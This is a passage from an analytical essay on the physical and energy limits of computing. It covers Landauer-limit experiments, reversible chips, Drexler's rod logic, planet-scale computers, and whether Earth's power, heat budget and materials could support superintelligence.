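The Landauer limit remained theoretical for fifty years because the heat from erasing one bit is far too small for an ordinary thermometer to detect. Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured this heat in 2012 by tracking a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser beam jumped rapidly between two points to create two neighbouring traps, and the trap holding the bead represented a 0 or a 1. To erase the bit, the researchers weakened the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the water to push the bead gently towards one side, and raised the barrier again.

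The team knew the forces on the bead at each moment, so they could calculate the heat from its path. Fast erasures released several times the Landauer limit. As the team slowed the procedure down to about 40 seconds, the average heat fell towards the limit, kT ln 2, and levelled off there. Individual runs sometimes released less heat than the limit because random thermal motion helped, but the average did not fall below it.

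Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise test in 2014. Their particle was only about 200 nanometres wide and had no physical traps around it. A camera tracked its position, and a computer continually adjusted the voltage on nearby electrodes to make the particle move as if it were in a double valley. This let them control the shape of the valleys. The average work, extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. When they put the particle through similar motions that erased nothing, the work fell almost to zero, so the energy had gone into the erasure and not just into moving the particle.

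Both experiments lowered a barrier so that the particle could wander between two places. They therefore don't answer Norton's question of whether another method could release less heat. But they show that a real device can reach the limit, which matters more for whether efficient computers are possible.

Neither device resembles a computer. An H100 goes through more than 70 billion clock cycles in the 40 seconds it took to erase one bit in Bérut's bead experiment. The measured heat also excludes the energy used by the laser, camera and control equipment, which was far more than the bead used.

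### Circuits that recover their energy

Engineers have also tried to make working circuits waste less energy. An ordinary transistor circuit applies the full voltage at once, and the rush of current turns the stored energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so less energy turns into heat and the power supply can recover much of the rest. To get the full benefit, the circuit must also use reversible logic.

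Superconducting circuits have gone furthest in combining low energy with speed. In 2020, Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University reported MANA, a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between superconductors that work as switches. Its data-processing part ran at up to 2.5 gigahertz. The team put the energy used each time a junction switches at 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below the Landauer limit at room temperature.

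MANA works at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is only 4 × 10⁻²³ joules. Its junctions use about 35 times that much, so it does not break the limit. If removing each joule of heat at that temperature takes 1,000 joules, a typical figure for large coolers, each switch uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules including refrigeration, or 500 times the room-temperature limit. The developers estimate that this is still about 80 times better than the equivalent part of an advanced conventional chip. A superconducting machine with as many switches as an H100 would need four million times as many junctions as MANA, and Josephson junctions are much larger than modern transistors.

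Vaire Computing, a London company, is trying to do the same with ordinary silicon at room temperature. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonator that powers it from the same chip. The resonator sends energy into the logic and gets part of it back in each cycle.

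Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports figures that apparently come from the company. Ice River had an energy recovery factor of 1.77 in a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 in an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, the adder needed 1/1.41, or 71%, of the normal energy, which matches the reported 30% saving. On the same reading, the capacitors needed 56%, close to the halving that Vaire had claimed earlier that year. Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune at the time that nobody had independently verified that claim.

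The circuits that achieved this were small. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row. The chip also uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, which is much older than those used for current AI chips. Moving an ordinary design from that process to a modern one would cut its energy use by more than 30%, so the test shows that energy recovery works but doesn't show that Vaire can compete with modern chips.

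Vaire's targets far exceed its results. Boing Boing (2025), relaying an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the company expects a future resonator with tiny moving parts to recover 99.97% of the energy. Earley hopes for a 4,000-fold improvement in 10 to 15 years. The two figures roughly agree, because a circuit that loses 0.03% of its energy each cycle uses about 3,300 times less than one that loses all of it. But the logic, wires and timing circuits also lose energy. They would all have to be nearly as efficient as the resonator, and no Vaire chip has shown that.

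Speed is the other difficulty. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's energy use to a quarter, so two such chips would do the work of the original on half the power. Slowing chips much further could require extra hardware that costs more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that running an H100 for five years took about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price, so saving all of it would not have covered the price of a second chip. Chips that run cool can sit closer together, which saves space, but the engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava told Science News that this also raises costs. He expects the technology to take a long time to spread.

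Other results are still simulations. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, in Sandia News, describes how researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank worked before he joined Vaire, modelled a small circuit in which every part is adiabatic. Such a simulation is good evidence about a few gates whose electrical behaviour engineers know well, but weaker evidence about a processor with billions of gates, where small timing errors and stray capacitance could add up to a large energy loss.

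The physics of low-energy computing is well confirmed for single bits and small circuits. No experiment has shown whether engineers can make it work in a large, fast processor. The most efficient proposals, such as mechanical computers made of molecules, exist only as designs.

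## Designs for computers that no one has built

Engineers can calculate how a machine would perform before they have the tools to make it. Bostrom took two of his figures from such calculations. One is 10²¹ instructions per second for Drexler's mechanical computer, which would be the size of a sugar cube. It would draw about 100 kilowatts, which is easy to supply, but nobody knows how to manufacture it. The other is 10⁴² instructions per second for a planet-mass computer that Bostrom credited to Robert Bradbury and that would need the power of a star.

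### How a design study works

A design study starts from measured quantities, such as the stiffness of diamond or the strength of a chemical bond. The designer chooses the shape of each part, then calculates its speed, the forces on it and the heat it gives off. Where a number is uncertain, the designer should assume a pessimistic value. If the machine still works by a wide margin, its calculated performance is the kind of lower bound that Bostrom relied on.

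Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, in the late 1840s but never built it. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made. The design was sound apart from a few small mistakes in the drawings.

Fusion power is a less successful example. In the 1950s, Lyman Spitzer's group at Princeton designed a full-size fusion power station before anyone had confined a hot plasma for long. Plasma then leaked out of the early experimental machines much faster than expected because of turbulence and other instabilities, which follow from known laws but had not yet been worked out. Using a pessimistic value for each number in a design does not protect it against an effect that the designer left out.

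Molecular machines are also hard to model. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* describes a gap between the field's two main modeling tools. Molecular mechanics treats atoms roughly as balls on springs and can handle large structures, while density functional theory calculates what the electrons do but is practical only for small ones. Methods for the sizes in between have usually been too approximate, too slow or both. A designer can therefore check a single chemical reaction carefully, but a whole moving part only roughly.

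### Drexler's rod logic

Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a computer made of stiff, diamond-like rods about a nanometre wide. The rods slide in channels and carry small knobs. A gate works as follows:

1. An input rod rests in one of two positions, meaning 0 or 1. An output rod crosses it at a right angle.
2. If the input is 1, a knob on the input rod sits in the path of a knob on the output rod. If the input is 0, the path is clear.
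3. A drive mechanism pulls the output rod through a spring. If the path is clear, the rod slides and its new position means 1. If a knob blocks it, the spring stretches and the rod stays at 0.
4. The drive relaxes, the spring gives back its energy, and the rod returns to its starting position.

When several input rods cross one output rod, the output is 1 only if every input is 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone. Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of molecular machines, describes a different linkage in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that computes AND, OR or NOT in a single movement instead of the three successive movements that Drexler's standard layout needs.

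Freitas also gives figures for Drexler's benchmark processor. It has a million gates and 10,000 registers, which store data between steps, in a cube about 400 nanometres wide. Its mass is about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, equal to that of roughly five billion carbon atoms. It runs at about a billion cycles per second on 60 billionths of a watt. That speed is plausible because the processor is so small. A push travels along a rod no faster than sound, which Sandberg puts at about 17 kilometres per second in diamond, and at that speed it could cross the processor in about a fortieth of a cycle.

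Each gate releases only 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, about 1/220 of the Landauer limit. This breaks no physical law, because the input rods are still in position after the gate acts, so no data has been erased. The gate loses energy only through friction and similar effects. The registers do erase data. The gates account for about 13 of the 60 billionths of a watt, and if the registers account for the rest, each uses about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle, less than twice the Landauer limit. That assumption is demanding because a register would have only a billionth of a second, while the glass bead in Bérut's experiment took about 40 seconds to get close to the limit. A much smaller part can move much faster while losing the same energy, but nobody has measured a part like this one.

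Estimates of the friction have also changed. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, gave about 10⁻²¹ joules per gate operation for an earlier version of rod logic, nearly 80 times the later figure. He compared it with a superconducting switch proposed by K. K. Likharev, which would in theory use 10⁻²⁴ joules at 4 kelvin. The switches in MANA, which works on closely related principles, use about a thousand times as much energy as Likharev's design, though they also run faster. Drexler's numbers could be too low by a similar factor even if his physics is correct.

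Heat also reduces reliability. At room temperature every rod vibrates, and a blocking knob could move aside long enough to let the output rod past. Larger parts would make such errors rarer, but they would use more energy and vibrate more slowly, which could limit the clock speed.

### The heat from a sugar cube

Reaching 10²¹ instructions per second takes 10¹² of these processors. Together they would weigh a tenth of a gram and fill about 6% of a cubic centimetre. At 60 billionths of a watt each, they would release 60 kilowatts of heat. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* rounds the efficiency to 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, which gives 100 kilowatts, about as much as 35 electric kettles. With Merkle's earlier figure for friction, the total would be about a megawatt.

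If 100 kilowatts had to leave through the faces of the cube, each square centimetre would carry 17 kilowatts, more than twice as much as a square centimetre of the Sun's surface. Sandberg has a formula for the largest ball of machinery that can cool itself by radiation alone. Simulations suggest that molecular gears may begin to fail at 600 kelvin. By Sandberg's formula, a solid ball of rod logic could stay below that temperature only if its radius were no more than 22 nanometres, which would make it smaller than one processor.

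Coolant would therefore have to flow through the cube. Water that warmed by 50 degrees would have to flow at half a litre per second. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, reported that Drexler assumed a very efficient coolant that absorbs heat by changing phase, as melting ice does. Bradbury gathered from indirect conversations with Drexler that pumping this coolant would still take tens of percent of the computer's power.

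The same processors could instead be spread through a cabinet, and data centres already cool racks of AI chips that draw about 100 kilowatts. Leaving out the cooling made the sugar cube look more practical than it is, but it barely affects the more important figure, the efficiency of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. If one instruction does at least as much as one 8-bit operation, this is about 1,400 times the rated efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin site and eight times the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary chips. Freitas adds that Merkle expected nearly reversible operation to improve efficiency by at least another factor of 100, but with a slower clock.

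Such efficiency would matter most if the brain does far more computing than most estimates suggest. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching one brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, the 100,000 brain-equivalents needed to outwork ten thousand experts would take 10²⁶ operations per second. Rubin chips at their rated efficiency would need 14 trillion watts to do this, about four times the world's average electricity use. Rod logic would need 10 billion watts, the output of about ten large power stations.

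### A computer with the mass of a planet

Bradbury (1999) described a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells of computers around a star, named after Russian dolls. It would use the star's entire output, about 10²⁶ watts, and all the useful building material in a solar system, about 10²⁶ kilograms (roughly the mass of Neptune). Multiplying 10²⁶ watts by rod logic's 10¹⁶ instructions per joule gives 10⁴² instructions per second, so the figure appears to be based on running Drexler's design on a star's output.

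Bradbury thought a solid planet would be a poor shape for such a computer. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), he argued that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used a star's power, and that friction in its coolant would waste most of its energy. He later estimated that moving the coolant would use more than 99.999% of the energy. In his nested shells, heat passes outwards from one layer to the next. *Reversible computing & MBrains* adds that each layer would use materials suited to its temperature.

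The Landauer limit shows how far such a computer is from anything Earth could power. If each operation erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the computer would release

10⁴² × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ watts

which is about 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could not stay at 300 kelvin either. Because the limit rises with temperature, an Earth-sized computer that lost heat only by radiation would settle at about 6,900 kelvin, hotter than the Sun's surface. One the size of Jupiter would settle at about 1,400 kelvin, still above the 1,000 kelvin or so that Sandberg allows for molecular matter.

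The builders would have to avoid nearly all erasures or find energy beyond the Earth. Even with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at most one operation in 17,000 could erase a bit, and friction would have to be negligible. Rod logic running on the same sunlight would perform about 2 × 10³³ instructions per second, which is less than a hundred-millionth of Bradbury's figure but still more than 10¹⁸ brain-equivalents.

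Sandberg worked through examples of both solutions in 1999. His "Zeus" is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres that computes reversibly at 4 kelvin. At that temperature it can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. Sandberg gives it up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, and at that rate it could erase only one bit in about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Cables would fill nearly all of the ball, and the processors would be in a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface.

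Zeus would also be slow to share information. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one local processing step takes. In a human brain, the crossing takes at most about ten times as long as a step. In Zeus, a signal between two typical points takes 0.03 seconds, during which a processor could switch 30 billion times.

Sandberg's other solution, "Uranos", is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a star like the Sun. It would have enough power for about 8 × 10⁴⁵ erasures per second, thousands of times more than Bradbury's figure would require at one erasure per operation. But signals would take eleven minutes on average to travel between distant parts. Sandberg also sketched a computer made of matter as dense as a neutron star, but he could not say whether such matter can hold the stable structures a computer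 needs.

None of these computers could be built from Earth's resources. Zeus alone would need 1.8 times the Earth's mass, nearly all of it carbon. The designs show how heat and delay constrain very large computers, but a much smaller computer has to support the claim that known physics and Earth's resources are enough for superintelligence.

### The problem of making the parts

Drexler's computer needs very little material, but it is hard to build because nearly every atom has to be in the right place. He proposed placing the atoms by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule on a tip and presses it against a chosen spot, where the molecule bonds.

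The dispute over this predates *Nanosystems*. Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) contains a challenge to the technical basis of Drexler's ideas, his rebuttal and a further round of replies. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize. He argued in 2001 that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and would have atoms stick to them.

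Drexler answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, bring molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together does not usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler said his machines would work without a solvent and would position molecules to control where they react, while ordinary chemical forces formed the bonds.

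Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's design, which used none, but he was right that each reaction needs to be shown to work. Also in 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others into the gaps, using mechanical force alone. This shows that mechanosynthesis is possible, but not that a tip could build a diamond rod with knobs on it. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published simulations of 65 reaction sequences for building diamond-like structures with nine kinds of tip, but such simulations still need experimental confirmation.

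The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. It accepted that one can calculate how such manufacturing might perform, but found that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency it would eventually reach, or which research would lead there. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Drexler moved in a similar direction, helping to write a 2007 roadmap that put more weight on starting with proteins and DNA, which already assemble themselves.

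Twenty years later, nobody has built a rod-logic gate. Laboratories can place a few atoms precisely or make many copies of something less precise. In 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported an 11-qubit processor based on nine phosphorus atoms in silicon. To place the atoms, its engineers use a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on the silicon surface, where phosphorus from a gas then settles. Chemists can fold DNA into designed shapes and make billions of copies at once, but DNA is soft and its smallest features are several nanometres across.

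A tip that placed one atom per second would take about 160 years to build a single processor, and the sugar cube would contain a trillion of them. If one placement in a million went wrong, each processor would contain about 5,000 misplaced atoms. To speed up construction, Drexler proposes having the machines build more machines. Forty doublings would turn one machine into about a trillion. But someone would have to build the first machine with existing tools, and nobody has a tested way to do that.

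Rod logic, a design from 1992, uses only known physics, but no one yet knows how to manufacture it. It is good evidence that computers can be far more efficient than today's, but weaker evidence that people can build them. Ordinary AI chips are more than a thousand times less efficient than rod logic would be, but factories already produce millions of them.

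## How much computing Earth's energy and materials could support

The electricity that data centres already use could run about 77 million brain-equivalents at the efficiency of today's best AI chips. Doing ten years of work by ten thousand experts in one year takes about 100,000 brain-equivalents. Energy is therefore unlikely to rule out superintelligence unless the brain does far more computing than most estimates. Raw materials are plentiful too, but chip factories are slow to build.

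### From watts to brains

The number of brain-equivalents that a power supply can run is

N = P × η ÷ B

where P is the power in watts, η is the energy efficiency in operations per joule, and B is the number of operations per second needed to match one brain. P times η gives operations per second, and dividing by B converts them into brains.

Three power supplies cover the range from what data centres use now to what the planet might conceivably provide. The first is the electricity that data centres used in 2025, which was 485 terawatt-hours according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour is a trillion watts for one hour, so this averages 55 billion watts over the 8,760 hours of a year. The second is the whole world's electricity use, which was 31,779 terawatt-hours according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil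 generation rise* (2026), or 3.6 trillion watts on average. The third is 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its whole surface, so 1% is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts.

The table combines these with three efficiencies for 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 20% utilization. Ho and colleagues estimated a limit of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for ordinary (CMOS) chips. The Landauer limit is 3.5 × 10¹⁷, assuming 1,000 bit erasures per operation. B is 10¹⁵ except in the last row.

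| Power supply | Today's chips | CMOS limit | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 (55 gigawatts) | 7.7 × 10⁷ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| World electricity in 2025 (3.6 trillion watts) | 5 × 10⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts) | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Data centres again, at 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain | 7.7 × 10⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |

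The data-centre row is an upper bound on what AI companies could run today, because data centres also store email, stream video and process payments, and most of their chips are older and less efficient than Rubin. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, put AI's share of data-centre use at 10% to 20%. That would leave 8 to 15 million brain-equivalents. The share has grown since then. The IEA finds that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

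The total is also somewhat uncertain. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body, counted 788 terawatt-hours for data centres in the same year. That figure would raise the row's value by about 60%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, all the world's data centres could run 770,000 brain-equivalents on today's chips, nearly eight times the 100,000 required. AI's share alone could run only 77,000 to 150,000, leaving little or no margin. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, the data centres could run 77 brain-equivalents and all the world's electricity could run 5,000, so superintelligence would require much better chips. With chips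 at the CMOS limit, the world's electricity could run more than four million.

The sunlight row is the least realistic. Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. Reaching the level in that row would take about 3,800 times as much. Solar output has been doubling roughly every three years, and at that rate it would get there in about 36 years, after twelve more doublings. If output instead grew each year by the same amount as in 2025, it would take more than 16,000 years. At 20% efficiency, in places where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa.

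### The argument that superintelligence needs too much power

The most direct challenge to these figures comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more power than civilisation has, and they estimate the amount with an equation:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they take to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same computing. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set G at eight billion, the population of the world, and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹³, the result is

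12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

This power is 2% of the Sun's output and about 64 million times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Matching one person with the same margin would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this depends on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that simulated mouse brain tissue in great detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one the same way would draw 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation would also run about 30,000 times slower than the brain, and matching the brain's speed would take 30,000 times the power.

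This derivation contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, but Stiefel and Coggan give 9 × 10⁸, four times as much. Multiplying the corrected figure by 30,000 gives an f of about 6.8 × 10¹², for which the equation gives 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts. That is still far too much power to supply, so correcting the error does not undermine their argument against superintelligence.

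The premise behind f matters much more. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they hold that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They point out that chemical and genetic processes in a single neuron affect its output, and they doubt that clever programming could avoid this computation. They allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the computation by a factor of 1,000, but they rightly say this would not be enough.

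Simulating an object can take far more computing than the object itself does. Simulating the voltage on every transistor in a pocket calculator may take millions of operations for each sum, although the sum itself takes far fewer. Scaled up to a human brain running at full speed, the Blue Brain simulation would need about 4 × 10²³ operations per second. This is more than 400 times the highest figure that Carlsmith considered, and 400 million times the 10¹⁵ that he thought would probably be enough.

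Neural networks that imitate the retina provide some evidence about how much detail a machine can leave out. Even the highest estimate based on them, 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain, is thousands of times less than simulating the molecules would require. Stiefel and Coggan could fairly reply that the retina is a small and unusually simple part of the brain, so the rest may not simplify as much. This is hard to refute because nobody has matched a whole brain. It leaves the true value of f uncertain, but it is no reason to set f at the amount of computing needed to simulate the molecules.

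The factor f also depends on the computer used. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule. The Frontier supercomputer performs 8 × 10¹⁰, so it would cut f about fifteenfold if it ran the simulation equally well.

A more reasonable f comes from asking how much power a chip needs to do 10¹⁵ operations per second. For Rubin this is 140 watts at its rated performance, which makes f about 12, or 710 watts at 20% use, which makes f about 59. With a round value of 10, the equation gives

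12 × 10 × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹² watts

or about 80% of the world's electricity. With 59 it gives 17 trillion watts, nearly five times the world's electricity. So a machine three times as powerful as every human brain combined would still strain the planet, even without the extreme value of f.

A superintelligence does not have to match all eight billion people, since they include infants and most adults spend their time on things other than research. If G is 100,000, representing ten thousand experts working at ten times human speed, and s and f stay at 3 and 59, the total falls to 210 megawatts. In that case, f would have to reach about a million before the machine needed all the world's electricity. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the total is 21 gigawatts, which is less than half of what data centres use now.

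Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle. They expect it to need computers that work more like living tissue, perhaps made of organic molecules, which would still obey known physics. *But won't we run out of data*, a page from the opposing side's If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about energy, noting that a human being runs on about 100 watts. The two sides disagree about whether silicon is good enough, and the equation's answer to that question depends on the value its user chooses for f.

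### How much room is left to grow

Forethought asked how far AI could progress before it ran into physical limits. It measured progress in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) and estimated the room for growth from three sources.

Software has the most room to improve, about twelve orders of magnitude, which is the middle of Forethought's range of nine to fifteen. Forethought estimates that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, equal to 32 years of computing at one brain-equivalent. It assumes that OpenAI will train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their time in focused study, learn from data of mixed quality,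 and have brains that evolved under biological constraints.

Forethought guessed the figure for GPT-6 by assuming that the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would equal the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest training runs at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028. If this outsider's estimate is right, Forethought's figure is nearly 80 times too high for the models of 2026. Using the lower number would reduce the middle of the range from twelve orders of magnitude to about ten. The extra four to ten orders are even less certain, since nobody has built a learning system that improves on the brain in those ways.

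Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by two orders of magnitude with the present kind of chip, based on the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and by about six in total with chips that approach the Landauer limit. It puts that limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule by assuming that an 8-bit operation erases only ten bits, which would require a largely reversible circuit. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the limit would be a little under five orders of magnitude above Rubin's rating.

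The third source is chip production, which Forethought estimates could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy on Earth. It estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power could multiply the energy the economy captures by about 3,000. Applied to today's electricity, these factors would give AI 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, about the same as the sunlight row of the table or somewhat more. The rest of the economy would use several times as much. Panels of 20% efficiency would have to cover nearly twice the Earth's land area to generate the total, so they would have to spread over the oceans or become much more efficient. This is a limit on energy, although Forethought calls it a limit on chip production, and the estimate does not include any factories.

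Adding the three gives 23 orders of magnitude on Earth. Forethought finds nine more in space, which the known-physics claim excludes. With the lower figures for software and chips, the total on Earth would be about 20. Both totals are so large that errors of a few orders of magnitude hardly matter to the claim, which requires only enough computing for a machine to outperform some tens of thousands of people. Neither total measures how much intelligence the extra computing would produce. Forethought also leaves out human constraints and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any of these limits.

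Training would not strain the energy supply either. Rubin chips running on the 55 gigawatts that data centres use could perform 10²⁹ 8-bit operations in about 15 days at 20% utilisation, and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in under five hours. This would take far more hardware than any company has, and the chips would have to work together without much delay.

### Waste heat

A computer turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and if it gains more than it loses, it warms until the two balance.

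The amount of heat that computing adds to the Earth's surface depends heavily on the source of its electricity. Fission and fusion add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Burning coal or gas also adds heat, by releasing energy that plants stored millions of years ago, and it emits carbon dioxide. Solar panels turn some of the sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway into electricity, which becomes heat at the data centre instead of under the panels.

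Human activity releases little heat by this standard. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Evans and Nam, an average of 19 trillion watts. If all of it became heat, that would be 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases and other human influences have a far larger warming effect, which *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts at 3.1 watts per square metre in 2025 compared with 1750, with a likely range of 2.35 to 3.83.

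To match that with waste heat alone, people would have to release

3.1 × (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts

where 5.1 × 10¹⁴ is the Earth's surface area in square metres. This is more than 80 times the present energy supply. It corresponds to less electricity than that, because a power station that turns heat into electricity at 40% efficiency releases 2.5 joules of heat for every joule it delivers. Fission or fusion plants of that kind would match present climate forcing when they generated about 630 trillion watts of electricity, some 175 times what the world uses. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, the heat would stop as soon as the power stations did.

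Waste heat could therefore limit very large machines. Generating the power in the table's sunlight row from fusion instead would release heat equal to about twice the present climate forcing. But limiting waste heat to a hundredth of that forcing would still allow 6 trillion watts of electricity, enough to run nearly nine billion brain-equivalents on today's chips.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect the Earth's capacity to absorb heat to become the main bottleneck on AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. That seems too soon. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Spread over the planet, that is about 1/15,000 of present climate forcing. If this use kept doubling every five years and all the power came from nuclear plants, the heat, including the plants' waste heat, would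 match present forcing about 60 years after 2030.

Zhu and Zhu also call solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe", but a very large solar array in a desert could warm the climate because panels reflect less sunlight than the ground they cover. If panels reflect 10% of sunlight and the desert reflects 35%, the Africa-sized array in the sunlight row would absorb about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts more than the bare ground, nearly as much as present climate forcing. The effect would be slightly smaller in practice because the air absorbs some of the light that a desert reflects, and much smaller if the panels floated on dark ocean. A solar farm for one 71-megawatt machine, enough for 100,000 brain-equivalents, would have no measurable effect on the global climate.

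Other studies consider energy use that never stops growing. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that growth of around 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself. In a thousand years, that rate multiplies energy use by about 21,000, which would bring the Earth's to more than three times the sunlight it absorbs. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a more extreme endpoint, the "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Ignoring the greenhouse effect, that would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 100,000 times the world's electricity use. The paper is right that efficiency cannot remove a limit on total power, but efficiency does determine how much computing is possible within that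 limit, and superintelligence does not require power use that grows for ever.

### Silicon, metal and factories

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, and chips contain very little of it. Chipmakers start from wafers, discs of pure silicon that are usually 30 centimetres wide and weigh about 130 grams. At 2,500 watts per chip, the 71-megawatt machine would need 28,000 Rubin chips. Even if each chip and its memory used up a whole wafer, a generous allowance, the machine would need less than four tonnes of silicon.

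Making the wafers into chips is much harder than finding the silicon. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered how many wafers it would take for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They judged that about 100,000 wafers would be easy to manufacture, but about a billion would be nearly impossible because of the investment required. Sanders had researched semiconductor physics and advised chip companies before he joined OpenAI.

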